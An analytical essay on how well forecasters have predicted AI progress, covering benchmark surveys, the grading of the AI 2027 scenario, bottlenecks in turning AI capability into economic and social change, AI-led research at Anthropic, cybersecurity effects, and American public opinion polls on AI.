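AI progress was still surprising experts in 2026. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance below 30%. The prize covers seven famous mathematical problems, only one of which had been solved at the time. AI met the condition in 2026, with the Navier–Stokes problem and then the Riemann hypothesis. Giving 60% to something that happens is not a mistake, but the forecast implied that it was unlikely to happen so soon. Spread evenly over the years to 2040, a 60% chance is about 6% a year, or less than 10% by the end of 2026.

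In April 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel how long METR's 80% time horizon would be by the end of the year. It was 1.5 hours at the time. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of 3.1 hours, so most of the progress the panel expected by December had already happened.

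People who expected fast progress did better on benchmarks. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses a survey of 421 people, most of whom learned of it through a newsletter on AI or its posts on X. Half of them thought that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. They predicted where several measures would stand at the end of 2025:

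| Measure | When the survey began | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research problems (a human expert scores 1) | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, faults in real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
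| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's biggest problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

The FrontierMath forecast is a little less impressive than it looks. OpenAI's o3 model raised the record from 2% to 24% around the time of the survey, so some of the forecasters may already have seen more than half of the year's rise.

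### Money, danger and public attention

The last two rows of the table cover AI's effects on society. The forecasters expected about half the revenue that the three companies earned, and roughly three times as much public concern as surveys found.

Part of the revenue error came from the survey, which gave a starting figure that was several months old. At the end of 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning about $6.4 billion a year. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, but tripling the correct figure would have given $19.2 billion, still far short of the actual $30.4 billion. So a group unusually bullish about AI underestimated how fast spending on it would grow. This counts against a simple version of the view that AI's capability advances faster than its use, though a company can buy AI long before it reorganises around it.

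Forecasters also underestimated one danger. OpenAI rates how much its models could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In 2025 it raised that rating from medium to high, which the median forecaster had given a 30% chance. Many had argued that AI would not invent truly new threats, and Epoch AI thinks they were right, but they had not expected AI to give non-experts meaningful help with known ones.

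Forecasts that AI would take over a whole occupation have a worse record. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because AI would be better at the job within five years. Hospitals were still hiring radiologists a decade later. Also in 2016, Ford promised a driverless car with no steering wheel for ride-hailing by 2021, but in 2022 it gave up and closed the joint venture developing the technology. In 2019 Elon Musk said that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. Tesla began offering paid rides in June 2025, with an employee in the passenger seat. In each case AI could already do much of the task at the time of the forecast, but the rest took far longer than the forecasters expected.

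### Seventy years of early dates

In 1958 two founders of AI, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and prove an important new theorem. The chess prediction took 39 years to come true. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do.

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, examined 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, going back to the 1950s. People most often predicted it would arrive in 15 to 25 years, which is soon enough to interest readers but distant enough that forecasters seldom have to answer for being wrong. The researchers also tested the old joke that people predict AI will arrive just before their own deaths, and found no evidence for it.

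Armstrong and Sotala's best-known result, that experts' predictions looked no different from anyone else's, is wrong. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced it to a misread spreadsheet, and Armstrong and Sotala both agreed. One column recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority, but they had apparently read it as recording whether the person was an expert. As a result, the futurist Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Rodney Brooks each counted as an expert in some rows and a non-expert in others.

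Armstrong then grouped the predictions by who had made them. Among people working specifically on AGI, 54% of predictions put it 10 to 25 years away, compared with 27% among other AI researchers and 13% among people who were neither researchers nor futurists. The data are sparse, but they suggest that people who choose to work on AGI expect it sooner, though not who is right. A prediction made in 2012 that AGI would arrive in 15 to 25 years refers to 2027 to 2037, so the most recent predictions in a dataset known for its failed predictions could still turn out to be correct.

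AI companies' own dates are hard to score because they seldom come with a probability. Anthropic has said it expects extremely capable AI by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* points out that some of the company's statements sound like a better-than-even forecast, and expects events to have clearly refuted that forecast by mid-2027. It also predicted that by early 2027 AI might roughly double the speed of research engineering, and would succeed more often than not at tasks that take a company's engineer a full day. Anthropic may well miss its date, but Redwood's prediction about task length now looks too low. Models already complete week-long tasks about half the time in METR's tests, and even if the tasks they can manage in typical work inside AI companies are only a third as long, that is more than a day.

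### What the grade for AI 2027 measures

In January 2026 the *Guardian* and several other outlets reported that Kokotajlo had postponed his prediction of AGI in 2027. He and his coauthors had never firmly predicted it. The AI Futures Project explained that 2027 was the year they thought most likely, not their median, the year by which they thought AGI had a 50% chance of arriving. Someone who gives 2027 a 20% chance, and every other year less, thinks 2027 is the most likely year but is still 80% sure that AGI will not arrive then. When *AI 2027* came out, Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031.

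The newspapers exaggerated the delay by comparing the old most likely year with the new median. The title *AI 2027* and the scenario's month-by-month narrative make that mistake easy. But the forecasts had moved later, with Kokotajlo's median at the end of 2030 and Lifland's at 2035 by that January. Later that year, both came to expect much faster progress.

*AI 2027* makes many numerical predictions that can be checked, and its authors have graded each one by estimating how fast the world is moving compared with the scenario. OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the scenario appeared in April 2025. The scenario predicted that valuations would reach $500 billion that June, but OpenAI reached that figure in October, after about six months instead of two. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of schedule, at about $20 billion a year against a predicted $18 billion.

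In February 2026, AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* estimated that overall progress was at about 65% of the pace AI 2027 had predicted. That figure is an average of category averages. Averaging the 15 predictions directly gives 75%, and their median is 84%, because seven of them were about computing power, which was mostly on schedule. AI Futures Project preferred the lower figure because it thought computing power was a less useful sign of progress than what AI could do with it.

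The choice of baseline can affect the result even more than the method of averaging. METR's 80% time horizon was growing slightly faster than in a typical run of the forecasters' model in which superhuman coding arrived in March 2027, at 1.04 times the pace. Compared with the curve they had published, which contained an error, it was growing about a third slower, at 0.66 times the pace.

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project raised the grade to between 70% and 90%. It had also stopped counting older predictions, such as those for benchmarks in mid-2025. One of these was a conspicuous miss, as the scenario predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by then and the best model scored 74.5%. The higher grade therefore does not by itself show that AI had sped up. The largest error in the new count concerned public attention to AI, which had barely risen on the survey measure the project had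 chosen. The project also counted its section on China as more of a miss, since Beijing had not merged its companies' AI projects as the scenario described.

Readers have judged AI 2027 more generously than its authors, who deserve some credit for their stricter assessment. *Checking in on AI-2027*, written in autumn 2025, put the world only about a month behind the scenario.

But no average of this kind tests the claim that made *AI 2027* famous. For its first year and a half, the scenario mostly describes better coding agents, larger data centres and rising revenue, which many people who reject its ending also expected. In the ending, AI automates AI research and reaches superintelligence within about a year, but this isn't due to happen until 2027. A scenario could therefore score 90% on the earlier predictions and still be entirely wrong about what follows.

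The best early evidence about the scenario's ending is how much AI already speeds up research. The scenario put this speed-up at 1.9-fold by the end of 2026. In February the speed-up was well behind schedule, mainly because the authors decided that they had overestimated it when they began. It may have nearly caught up since then if Lifland and his colleagues are right that AI is now making progress at Anthropic 1.7 times as fast, though the two figures do not measure quite the same thing. Time horizons are further behind. At the scenario's pace, AI would be completing tasks of about three working weeks with 80% reliability by the end of this year, but in November the best models managed one-week tasks only about half the time.

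### A curve that reaches infinity

The most thorough check of the original forecasting model came from a computational physicist who writes as titotal and did the work in their spare time. In June 2025, titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, went through the code as well as the published explanation. The main target was an assumption about time horizons to which the forecasters gave roughly a 40% weight. The 80% horizon started at 15 minutes and took 4.5 months to double, and each later doubling took 10% less time than the one before. The time needed for infinitely many doublings is then

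$$4.5 + 4.5(0.9) + 4.5(0.9)^2 + \dots = \frac{4.5}{1-0.9} = 45 \text{ months}$$

The horizon becomes infinite in less than four years, whatever its starting value. Even if it started at a nanosecond and a superhuman coder required a horizon of a trillion years, the curve would still predict one before 2030. Such a curve can be a fair approximation over a short period, but the date it gives depends almost entirely on the 10% figure, for which the model allowed no uncertainty.

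The results since then do little to settle the matter. The model with the 15-minute horizon came out in February 2025. Steady doubling every 4.5 months from then gives about 2.3 hours by early May 2026, and the accelerating curve gives about 3.2 hours. METR measured 3.1 hours for Mythos Preview. That seems to favour the accelerating curve, but Mythos Preview was unusually strong for its date, and METR's margins of error are much wider than the gap between the two curves. Although the curves are almost impossible to tell apart after a year, by November 2028 the steady curve reaches 256 hours, or a little over six working weeks, while the accelerating curve reaches infinity.

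The blogger titotal made the same point by drawing six curves through the data available in 2025, each with a plausible story behind it. The curves gave arrival dates for superhuman coders ranging from mid-2026 to never. In the critique, titotal also found that the forecasters had fitted a curve to a research benchmark but had not used the result in their simulations. When titotal ran the model backwards, it implied that AI research was already going 66% faster than in 2022, although one of the forecasters had estimated that AI tools were speeding up algorithmic progress by only 3–30%.

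Lifland and Kokotajlo paid titotal a $500 bounty and agreed to fix several mistakes, but maintained that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility. Lifland moved his median for AGI from 2031 to 2033 that July, partly because of corrections to the model, and the team replaced the model in December. The corrections may not have brought them closer to the truth, since by November 2026 the same forecasters expected automated AI researchers in 2027. A badly built model can still give roughly the right date, but nobody could have known from this model whether its date was roughly right, and its graphs gave readers little reason to trust it.

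Sarma and colleagues recommend that institutions independent of the AI companies test influential forecasts as rigorously as people test climate and economic models, but in this case a volunteer did the testing.

### From benchmarks to AGI dates

So far there is little sign that success on short-range questions makes someone's long-range forecasts about AGI more credible. In the 2022 tournament, participants' short-range accuracy had almost no correlation with how much long-term risk they saw. In the survey on 2025, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 scored about the same as those who expected it later.

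This makes sense if people disagree about what benchmark results mean. Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize who has argued that AGI is decades away, could both predict a rapid rise in test scores. They differ over how well those scores measure AI's ability to do a whole job, so higher scores cannot settle their disagreement.

Several AI successes may also amount to only one piece of evidence. On each of the tournament's four benchmark questions, the experts assigned the actual outcome two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the questions were independent, the four results together would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But all four depended heavily on language models getting better at reading and reasoning, so a single run of technical progress could have produced all of them. Counted as one observation, they favour the experts by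 between two and four to one. That is a modest reason to lean towards the experts on AI, and over all the resolved questions the two groups were about equally accurate.

Individual forecasters in the tournament also failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other predicting that the present trend would continue. The rules did well partly because many questions were about rare disasters or quantities that change slowly. Assuming no change would have worked very badly for AI benchmarks. Extending trends is more credible, at least over a year or two, and even the groups' combined forecasts were not clearly more accurate than that rule.

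People also remember the forecasts that came true. In 2018, Kokotajlo's median date for AGI was about 2070. He changed it to 2050 in early 2020, 2030 by that November, 2027 at the end of 2022 and late 2030 in January 2026. Whatever happens, someone will probably be able to quote one of these dates as remarkable foresight. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, avoids this problem by scoring every prediction it makes. Of its 69 forecasts from 2018 to 2025, it counts 33 as right, 13 as partly right and 23 as wrong. Even a complete record is hard to interpret unless the forecasts have probabilities attached, because a 48% success rate is excellent for unlikely events but poor for near certainties.

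A forecast can also look more accurate than it is when it is scored too early. The 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, argued that AGI by 2027 was strikingly plausible. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) found three of the essay's eight major predictions on track and one, that open models would fade, clearly wrong. It gave no verdict on the other four.

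The tournament's AGI questions are still open, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm that AGI exists. Rose Hadshar, who analysed the answers with the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that superforecasters gave this a 1% chance by 2030 and about 21% by 2050, while AI experts gave 9% and 46%. If Bostrom affirms it by 2030, that would be far stronger evidence that the superforecasters were too cautious than any benchmark result. It would be weaker evidence that the experts forecast well, because only five of them answered the question and they also thought it unlikely by then.

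The groups also disagreed about the economy. The median superforecaster gave a 2.75% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in any year before 2100, while the median expert across all fields gave 19%. Such growth is much closer to what people mean by transformative AI than a mathematics medal is, but if it never happens, no one can confirm that until the end of the century.

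## How fast AI capability turns into social change

In 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked ten superforecasters and eight specialists in AI forecasting how likely it was that AI progress would triple in speed before 2029. The superforecasters' median was 8% and the specialists' was 20%. When both groups assumed that AI already beat human researchers at open-ended, month-long projects, their medians were close, at 18% and 20.5%.

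The specialists and superforecasters still disagreed about how AI progress would affect the world. They gave probabilities for four extreme events, such as the world's energy use doubling or halving within a year. The specialists' median was above 18% for each event, and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. The gap remained even when they supposed that AI progress had sped up threefold or tenfold, because superforecasters expected physical obstacles and human intervention to limit the effects. Eighteen people are too few to prove much, but their answers suggest that the two groups would disagree about the effects on society even if they agreed about AI research.

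### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI can do a paid freelance job from start to finish. The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI built it from 240 real projects, which came from 358 freelancers and were worth $144,000 in total, or about $600 each, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. The work includes architecture, video, audio, data analysis and web applications. Human evaluators compare the AI's work with a paid professional's work on the same project. The automation rate is the share of projects on which they judge the AI's work at least as good.

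The best AI agent scored 2.5% in October 2025 and about 16% in July 2026. In November, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

People on both sides of the debate have used the index. United Nations University's *Beyond the Hype* treated the first score as a reality check, since AI had failed at more than 97% of the projects. Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, presented the July score as evidence of rising automation. *Beyond the Hype* was accurate about 2025 but a poor guide to the following year. Some of the rise came from better software around the models, which the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* mentions in discussing the July results. That matters for judging the models, but much less for freelancers, whose clients can use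 the better software too.

The 41.3% score measures AI's success on projects that start from a finished brief, not the share of freelance work it has taken. Freelancers often have to help clients work out what to ask for, and clients have to check whether each result is good. Suppose a freelancer charges $600 for a project, and an AI attempt costs $80, mostly for the client's time in checking it. If the client tries AI first and hires a freelancer when it fails, the average cost is $665 at a 2.5% success rate and about $432 at 41.3%. Trying AI first saves money once the success rate passes about 13%.

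On these invented numbers, using AI went from wasting money to clearly saving it during 2026, so steady improvement could change behaviour fairly suddenly. But if checking were harder and each attempt cost $320, AI would need a success rate above 53% to save money. It would still fall short of that, so the client should still hire the freelancer.

### From code to software that people use

Programmers took up AI earlier than most workers, so any effect on finished products should appear early in software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched developers who started using an AI tool with similar developers who had not, then compared changes in their output. Tools that complete a line of code raised coding activity by 40%. Adding agents that work alongside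 the programmer brought the increase to 140%, and agents that work on their own brought it to 180%.

Much less of the increase reached users:

| What the researchers measured | Increase |
|---|---|
| Commits (saved changes to code) | Up to 180% |
| Projects | 50% |
| Releases | 30% |
| New apps in four large marketplaces | Moderate |
| Total use of apps in those marketplaces | None |

The figures for projects and releases come from MIT Sloan's account of the work. Quartz (2026) reports a wider gap for the latest tools, with 741% more lines of code but 20% more releases.

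Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern by human bottlenecks, and put the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort at 0.25. This number describes how easily one can replace the other, and 0.25 is very low. A standard formula shows what it implies. Let *M* be AI effort, *H* human effort and *Y* output, and suppose for illustration that the two have equal weight:

$$Y=\left(\tfrac{1}{2}M^{-3}+\tfrac{1}{2}H^{-3}\right)^{-1/3}$$

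The exponent is 1 − 1/0.25 = −3, where 0.25 is the elasticity. If *M* and *H* both start at 1, output is 1. Raising AI effort by 180%, to 2.8, raises output by 24%. If human effort stayed the same, even unlimited AI effort would raise output by only 26%.

People who expect gradual change can reasonably say that writing code was never the slowest part of making software. The marketplace result supports their view less strongly, because people have limited time for apps. A better app may take users from a worse one, leaving total use flat even if software had improved a great deal. The data also come from a paper published in May 2026, and AI tools have improved considerably since.

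*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a software firm whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should use AI to double their output within a year. Output was measured in pull requests, which are proposed changes that a colleague reviews before they join the main code. The data covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests.

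The firm's output had roughly doubled by April 2026, the tenth month. Output hardly changed at the announcement. A developer's output rose by about 12% when they began to use AI and kept rising as they used it more. Longer hours explain at most a fifth of the increase, and pull requests grew larger, so developers were not just splitting their work into smaller pieces. Nearly all the gain came in newer code, with almost none in the oldest parts of the codebase.

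Each reviewer then had about twice as many pull requests to handle. Within months, automated review covered more changes than human review did, and more and more of the remaining human reviewers approved changes without comment. The share of changes that developers later had to reverse stayed flat, which is reassuring, though some design mistakes take years to cause trouble. The researchers regard the firm as close to a best case because it was enthusiastic about AI and did not limit spending on the tools. They also could not randomly assign developers to use AI, so the exact size of its effect is uncertain.

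### Why the last steps matter most

Suppose an insurer takes ten days to settle a claim. Clerks spend eight days on the paperwork, and the file then waits two days for a manager's signature. If AI does the paperwork ten times faster, it takes 0.8 days, but the manager still takes two. The whole process is faster by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{0.2+\frac{0.8}{10}}\approx 3.6$$

If paperwork takes 80% of the time in a process, completing it instantly would make the whole process only five times faster. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law, and it is the main reason to expect large gains on individual tasks to produce modest gains overall. The table shows how the overall speedup changes as AI takes over more of the process.

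| Share of the work AI speeds up | AI is 10 times faster | AI is 100 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3.6 times faster overall | 4.8 times |
| 90% | 5.3 times | 9.2 times |
| 99% | 9.2 times | 50 times |
| 100% | 10 times | 100 times |

The limit holds only while people keep doing the remaining steps in the same way. If AI is 100 times faster, raising its share of the work from 80% to 90% increases the overall speedup from about 5 times to about 9, while going from 99% to 100% increases it from about 50 times to 100. A process can therefore improve slowly for years and then speed up abruptly when AI takes over the last human step. People who expect gradual change and people who expect an explosion can both use this table, but they disagree about how long AI will take to reach the last few rows.

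An organisation can also redesign the process. If the insurer lets AI approve small claims without a manager's signature, those claims take 0.8 days instead of ten, a 12.5-fold speedup. The software firm did something similar when automated reviewers took over much of the checking. Such a change can be quick, but the manager may have been catching fraud before signing, and the insurer might not find out until it has paid many false claims.

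### AI that works on AI

Bottlenecks matter most in AI research, because removing them could start recursive self-improvement. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, is the company's first attempt to report regularly how much of this research AI does. Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February.

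Anthropic counted a task as "led" by AI if AI did most of it from a high-level instruction while people only supervised. This is one level on a scale from Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to AI working entirely alone. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the tasks but worked entirely alone on none. According to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet IT之家, Anthropic compiled about 15,000 tasks from its work records, chat messages and documents from July and sorted them into categories. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated how automated it was.

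The rise is probably too large for rating errors to explain. But the exact figure depends on one Claude model's judgment of how much other Claude models contributed. The figure is also a poor measure of speed. If all the tasks took equally long, and Claude finished the 26% it led instantly while people did the rest at their old pace, all the work together would go only 1.35 times as fast. The actual speed-up could be larger, since Claude also helps with most of the other tasks, or smaller, if the tasks people still lead take longer than the ones Claude leads.

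Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* compares estimates of how much faster staff would have to work to double the pace of AI progress, given that experiments also need computing power. Redwood's own guess is about five times faster, the AI Futures Project's model implies about eight, and Anthropic's statement at the time implied about 40. The same measured increase in staff speed could therefore mean that the pace of AI progress is close to doubling or that it has hardly changed.

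METR's November assessment, which found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, counts against the highest of these estimates. Lorica notes that METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated" progress, which requires the pace to double, plausibly because of AI. The company said in its share-sale filing that it might meet this threshold imminently. Cotra thinks it already has, and calculates that superintelligence would follow within a year if the acceleration compounded. She calls this a naive extrapolation, and it assumes that AI will get better at every part of research that now slows progress.

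### Work that a computer can check

Much of METR's evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, and AI has advanced furthest on those. A program can test whether code runs, a proof is valid or a model trains faster. An AI can then make thousands of attempts and keep the ones that work, and its developers can train it on the results. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an experiment in which AI agents looked for better ways to train a strong model using supervision from a weaker one. The agents closed 97% of the performance gap the experiment measured, while two human researchers closed 23%.

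Open-ended research has no such score. Somebody has to choose a question worth asking, decide what evidence would answer it and recognise when an approach has failed. Experts can judge the results, but slowly and not very consistently. When the AI conference NeurIPS gave the same papers to two committees, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. Automated judges are much worse. In *How Far Are We From True Auto Research?*, human reviewers scored accepted papers 1.52 points above rejected ones on average, while an automated reviewer separated them by only 0.25 points. An AI trained on such a reviewer's scores would learn little about what makes research good.

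In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of work directly for CRUX, a project that evaluates AI on long, realistic tasks. They gave an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished NeurIPS submissions. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 for model use, additional computing power for experiments and full internet access. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded its work as they would a conference submission.

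The agents completed all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both papers, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had proposed ideas much like the authors' own, then dismissed them after tests on small or artificial datasets. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours. They sent drafts to AI reviewers dozens of times, and no reviewer recommended acceptance. The agents usually responded to the reviews by adding caveats instead of redesigning the research, and finished with more than half of the $3,000 budget unspent.

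Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the work and may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one test with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures. Companies have released stronger models since, and the team plans to test some. METR found in November that its staff judged none of the AI-designed tests useful, which suggests that the weakness has lasted beyond the models in the CRUX trial.

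These results are compatible with Anthropic's 26% because Anthropic's staff choose the research questions and write the high-level instructions, whereas the CRUX agents had to decide for themselves what was worth pursuing. If training on checkable tasks produces good research judgment, the last human steps in AI research could disappear quickly. Otherwise, people will remain the bottleneck however fast AI writes code, though companies could partly get around this by running far more experiments than any human team could and having people choose among the results.

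### What national statistics can show

The American economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, according to the government's revised estimate of 25 November, covered in Axios' *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026). The US Bureau of Labor Statistics found that output per hour in nonfarm businesses had grown 2.1% in a year, a rate near the bottom of its range over the past two years. International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) reported that pay and benefits were 49.6% of national income. If the share stays at that level, 2026 will be the first year below half since records began in 1929.

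Fast growth and a falling share of income for workers can occur without machines replacing labour, although someone who expects rapid change could cite them as evidence of it. Some of the growth comes from building data centres, which adds to output before the AI inside them does any useful work. The labour share can fall without anyone losing a job if profits rise faster than wages. Berger (2026) reports in *BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)* that unemployment fell to 4.03% in November, its lowest since January 2025. Payrolls shrank by 6,000 in the same month, which he considers ordinary noise.

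Businesses report wide use of AI but small effects. Orrell (2026), in *THE DAILY SCRAPE*, summarises an international survey of executives in which 78% of firms used AI. The executives estimated that it had added 0.2 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the previous three years, with almost no net effect on employment, and they expected it to add 0.6 points a year over the next three. Their expectations may be too high. In a McKinsey survey about a year ago, 32% of respondents expected AI to shrink their workforce within twelve months. Rike and Buchanan (2026), in *AI Is Changing Who Gets Hired Before It Changes How People Work*, report that only 14% said it had in this year's survey.

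Hiring may change before total employment does, because a firm can stop recruiting without dismissing anyone. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that people with up to a year's experience made up 7% of new hires at the 15 largest technology companies in late 2025, down from 15% in 2023. Some forecasters attributed the drop to AI and others to the wider economy.

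AI could transform one industry and barely show up in national data. Suppose software is 2% of the economy and AI raises its output by 30% over three years. National output would rise by 0.6% in total, or 0.2 percentage points a year. That is too small to pick out, because ordinary changes in productivity growth are larger.

Economy-wide statistics that show little effect from AI in 2026 also fit both forecasts, since neither decades of reorganisation nor an explosion that starts inside a few AI companies would be expected to change them much yet. The two forecasts should diverge later. If AI research is fully automated and productivity outside the AI industry still grows at about 2% a year for several years afterwards, that will be strong evidence against the explosive view. A lasting rise to several times that rate would be equally strong evidence against the gradual view.

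### Software flaws

AI's ability to attack software rose sharply in 2026, and the effects did not depend on organisations adopting AI. In April, Anthropic gave its new model Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, so that they could secure their software before others had similar tools. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found that the model's ability to exploit flaws was about seven months ahead of the previous trend, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. Defenders had a head start of about two months before Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public on 9 June, with safeguards against misuse (Nolan, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, 2026).

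Hard-to-check results and slow adoption usually delay AI's effects on society, but they do less to delay its effects on cybersecurity. AI can practise attacking software as it practises mathematics, because each attempt either succeeds or fails. A flaw in widely used software exposes everyone who runs it, including a hospital that has never bought an AI tool. The hospital needs to install a fix as soon as one exists, but its staff may need months to test changes to the systems they rely on.

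Rushing to patch flaws that AI has found can also cause failures. In November 2026, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency within a week. The Associated Press reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026) that there was no evidence of a cyberattack or of a link between the outages. But organisations were racing to patch such flaws, and the US director of national intelligence attributed the agency's outage to this patching.

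Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that adaptation should work this way, with defenders using the new tools first and institutions surviving a rough period. Even so, there were only months in which to adapt. A government that had planned its cyber defences around the earlier trend would have lost seven of those months when a single company finished training a model.

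## What the public and financial markets expect

Voters can punish a government that ignores AI, and investors lose money if they misjudge it, so both have reasons to form a view. Most Americans say AI is dangerous, but few rank it among their main concerns. The public also expects AI to advance more slowly than experts do. Investors pay very high prices for shares in AI companies, but for years they also lent to the US government at interest rates that suggested fairly ordinary economic growth.

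### What polls about AI measure

A poll on AI may measure how much people worry about it, whether they believe it will be powerful soon, how high they rank it among their concerns, or whether they would give something up to make it safer. News stories often treat one of these as evidence of another, even though the same person can score high on one and low on another. For example, a retired teacher may think AI will probably ruin the world one day but expect little change in her lifetime. She may vote based on prescription prices and tell a pollster that AI companies should slow down.

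In a September 2026 Politico poll, 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI "will destroy humanity" (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic*, 2026). Among both Trump and Harris voters, 17% called it almost certain. The poll followed warnings from industry figures (Anadolu Agency, *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity*, 2026).

Poll results on AI risk depend heavily on how the question is worded. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026), published on 30 September, found that 73% of respondents were concerned about a potential threat to human survival, but people can be concerned about something they think improbable. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters, conducted between 29 May and 3 June, in which 27% thought AI was likely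 to cause human extinction. In a Future of Life Institute survey (2025), half of Americans thought advanced AI was very likely to cause significant harm to humanity if companies developed it without proper safeguards. Someone who expects good safeguards could agree with that without being worried.

Since 2021, Pew Research Center has asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned or more excited. The share who were more concerned was 37% in 2021, 52% in August 2023 and 50% in June 2025. Most of the rise came around the time ChatGPT appeared, and concern then stayed roughly level for two years while AI models improved substantially.

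Americans are unusually worried about AI. When Pew surveyed 25 countries in spring 2025, the median share of people who were more concerned than excited about it was 34%. The share was about 50% in the United States and Italy, but only 16% in South Korea.

### Worried, but not expecting much soon

In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the public and its experts some of the same questions, including when AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The public's median answer was 2037, seven years later than the experts'.

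The public also expected AI to have smaller effects than experts and superforecasters did. On Nate Silver's scale of technological importance, where credit cards are at level 7 and electricity is at level 8, the public on average expected AI to reach 7.25 by 2040, compared with 8.06 for experts and 7.89 for superforecasters. Among people who had answered the same question nine months earlier, superforecasters had raised their estimate by 0.39 and experts by 0.20, but the public by only 0.07. Only 42% of the public expected AI's overall impact on the United States over 20 years to be positive, compared with 57.5% of experts and about 70% of superforecasters.

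Many people therefore seem to expect AI to be both less powerful and less beneficial than experts do. This is compatible with the Politico result if they picture the destruction of humanity as a distant danger. The panel's members also fill in long forecasting surveys, which may encourage more measured answers than an opinion poll question about doom.

In AP's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026), 64% held that view. This doesn't show that they expect much from AI, since a person can think it is moving too fast and still expect it to take decades to transform society. In a March 2026 Quinnipiac poll, a slight majority said AI was developing faster than they had expected. That comes closer to showing a change in belief, but it doesn't show how fast they now expect AI to develop.

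### Low on the list

Only 6% of the voters in Jain's poll named AI as one of their two top issues. A quarter of all voters thought AI would probably cause human extinction but did not rank it as a top issue, while about 2% thought extinction likely and did rank it as one. Roughly 7% of the voters who thought extinction likely (2 out of 27) therefore called AI a top issue, hardly more than among voters in general. The others may think extinction is far off or that nobody can stop it, or they may not have meant the answer very seriously.

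However, a low ranking doesn't necessarily mean that voters consider AI unimportant. In September, AI came 22nd among voters' issues, but the pollster David Shor, whom Hashim and colleagues quote, described it as approximately tied with crime, which few people would call unimportant. Results also depend on how pollsters ask the question. Gallup asks Americans to name the country's most important problem without giving them a list, and only about 0.6% named technology at the end of 2025. Nearly eight in ten adults told the Annenberg Public Policy Center that they had heard at least a moderate amount about AI, so lack of information doesn't explain the low ranking.

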